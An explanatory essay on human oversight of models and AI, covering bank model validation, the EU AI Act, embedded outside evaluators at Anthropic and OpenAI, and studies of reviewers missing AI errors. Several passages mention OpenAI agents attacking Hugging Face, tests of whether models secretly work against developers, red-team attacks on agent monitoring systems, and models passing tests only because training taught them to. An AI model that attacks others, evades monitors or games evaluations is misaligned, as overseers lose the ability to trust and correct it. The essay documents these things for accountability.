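The guidance didn't prevent JPMorgan Chase from losing about $6 billion in 2012 on the "London Whale" trades. That January the bank had adopted a new model, approved by its own review group, that roughly halved the risk it reported on a large portfolio. The bank's investigation later found that staff ran the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and that one formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The traders wanted the approval quickly because the old model showed them over their limit. The reviewers were formally independent, but they were understaffed and working to the traders' deadline.

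A study of German banks suggests that the underlying problem is common. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that where a bank's own default estimates set the capital it had to hold, default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the bank had predicted. The same banks predicted defaults accurately where their estimates didn't affect capital requirements. The supervisor had approved these models, so approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to choose one that understates risk. Neither case shows how many bad models the American rules stopped, because models that validators reject don't make the news.

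American regulators have loosened the rules. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the 2011 letter. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), it ties the amount of checking to how much a model matters to the bank. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Bank managers could always ignore advice, but they had good reason to fear an examiner's written criticism, so this change removes much of what made the old guidance effective.

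The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, although it covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a statistical formula that scores a loan application but not to a chatbot that summarizes the application for the loan officer. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks still have a general duty to manage the risks of such tools, and that the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI. A careful bank can still apply the old method to its chatbots, but examiners won't hold it to that particular method.

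### The EU AI Act

The European Union wrote human oversight into law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, marks exams or helps the police.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that a person can oversee it while it is in use. That person must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the system identifies people by their faces or bodies at a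 distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

A hospital manager and a software engineer can disagree about how dangerous the software is and still have the same duty to oversee it. Breaching that duty can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

But these duties don't apply yet. The Act's bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Its rules for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed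 on December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Companies may be preparing, but their compliance can't be measured yet.

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use automated tools to choose among candidates have had to get a yearly bias audit and post the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 that had posted an audit. Some of the rest may not have used such tools, and others could decide that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a missing audit broke the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance,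 while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The European Court of Justice has ruled on a similar loophole in an older data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machine. Schufa, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held in 2023 that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A human signature is therefore not enough to avoid that law, though someone still has to find out how carefully the person considered the decision.

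### Outsiders inside AI companies

The developers of the most capable AI have accepted some outside checks that no law requires. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit METR access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything they rest on, since some of it would help criminals or competitors.

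Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories they agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and reveal that it had relied on the missing evidence.

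A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the material, but not withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for it by 11 December.

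OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
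| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, with no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |

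OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information and for delays in publication. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), don't allow a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can approve Transluce's staff and decide each request for more access. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors get information that the public won't.

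In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Those two appear to need OpenAI's approval for each employee they talk to properly. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to add people to the approved list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Von Arx's complaint is serious because, at NASA, the most important facts about the O-rings were in arguments between engineers, not in the documents that reached senior officials.

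Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners, who work inside large banks. The two are most alike in the access they provide. But a bank can't choose its examiners, set their assignment or withhold a document because it is commercially sensitive. METR can tell the public more than examiners can, since examiners usually have to keep their findings secret. However, it lacks their power to order changes.

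An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has to stay on good terms with it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, openly describes this pressure. Any company could have left without the public knowing. METR pushed back only on redactions it thought important, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR still stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. Companies can also refuse to be evaluated. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

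Still, METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which one or two outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that its hosts, Anthropic and OpenAI, use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new weaknesses in both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Without access, outsiders would have had little basis for that disagreement. It is much harder to see from outside whether such findings change what a company builds.

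Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready for such audits. Financial auditors check accounts against accepted rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and good scores may only mean that training taught the model to pass the tests. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence so that researchers could debate it and develop standards. Anthropic's redactions show how much more companies would have to disclose.

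### Who pays and who can refuse

| Route | Who pays | Who can refuse | What happens without a visible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insured company, through premiums and the controls it must buy | The insurer can exclude AI, and the company can go without cover | Insurers compete on price and ask for less |
| Bank supervision | The bank, which employs the validators | A bank can't refuse an examination, but it can now depart from the guidance without criticism for that alone | Examiners keep coming, but regulators may loosen the rules |
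| EU AI Act | Providers and users of the system, plus public regulators | Nobody covered by the law, though companies may argue that it doesn't cover them | The duties apply anyway, if lawmakers don't postpone them |
| Voluntary access | Mostly the evaluator's donors, with equipment and computing power from the company | Either side | The company may see little reason to offer it |

Funding affects these routes to oversight differently. Banks pay the validators who check their models, so the validators' independence depends on who can fire them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. In August, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from funders. Outside evaluators who rely on donors avoid the most obvious affiliation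 bias, but the donors may share their fears. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

Disasters helped bring about all four routes. Cyber insurers lost money to ransomware, bank regulators had lived through the 2008 financial crisis, and Altman's promise followed the attack on Hugging Face. Europe's law is a partial exception, because legislators wrote much of it before the harms occurred, but it is also the route that companies have tested least. A requirement adopted after a loss usually addresses that particular loss, as reinforced cockpit doors did. Much of the damage from an AI failure may also fall on outsiders, and a company's insurer has no reason to demand precautions against losses that neither of them will pay for.

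### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Adopting oversight often means having a person review the AI's output before it affects a decision. The evidence so far on whether these reviewers catch mistakes is mostly discouraging.

In a Pakistani trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which warned them to be critical of its advice, and they were free to ignore it. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

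Experience helps radiologists reject wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46%.

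*Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labeling task. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or education did, and skeptics caught more errors. A company that lets its keenest AI users do the checking may therefore miss more errors. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. Making them correct each error they flagged led them to accept more wrong suggestions, probably because flagging an error meant extra work.

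Better AI makes a reviewer's job harder in one respect, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved 99 correct answers in a row is also looking for something rare, much like a doctor who has never seen a vaccine cause a seizure.

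A reviewer can also make a good system worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to do better than the people alone when they were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

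The design of human oversight can change its results. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women used AI to sort mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, guided by the AI's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. Radiologists in the AI-supported group detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, and no more cancers appeared between screenings than in the comparison group. These radiologists had their own skill, and the system directed their time to the scans where a second opinion was most likely to matter. Both advantages are missing when a person approves every output of a system that already outperforms them.

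### Too much oversight, or only the appearance of it

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He says people can't do the oversight these rules require, and that their presence makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives its makers someone to blame. Human review can also be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims that a computer had picked out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Legally, a doctor had reviewed every claim. Cigna called the report misleading.

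Thorough human review of AI decisions costs money. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year with an error rate of 1%, and a person who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes reviewing each decision. The review costs $500,000. If the reviewers catch 70% of the 1,000 errors, each one costs about $714 to find, and if they catch 20%, each costs $2,500. That may be worth paying to catch a wrongly refused surgery but not a misfiled email. Adding too many checks also makes each one less effective. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts in prescribing software, and someone who dismisses that many alerts will eventually dismiss an important one.

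Defenders of oversight can accept all this as an argument against untested checks. American airport security has long used software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners examine, which keeps screeners alert and shows what each one misses. A hospital or bank could plant known errors among an AI's outputs in the same way. If its reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, it could estimate that they find about 70% of such errors, give or take 13 points. AI optimists and pessimists can both use that figure, and if it is close to zero, both should want to replace the check. METR's three-week attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems were similar tests, except that the testers needed the companies to give them access.
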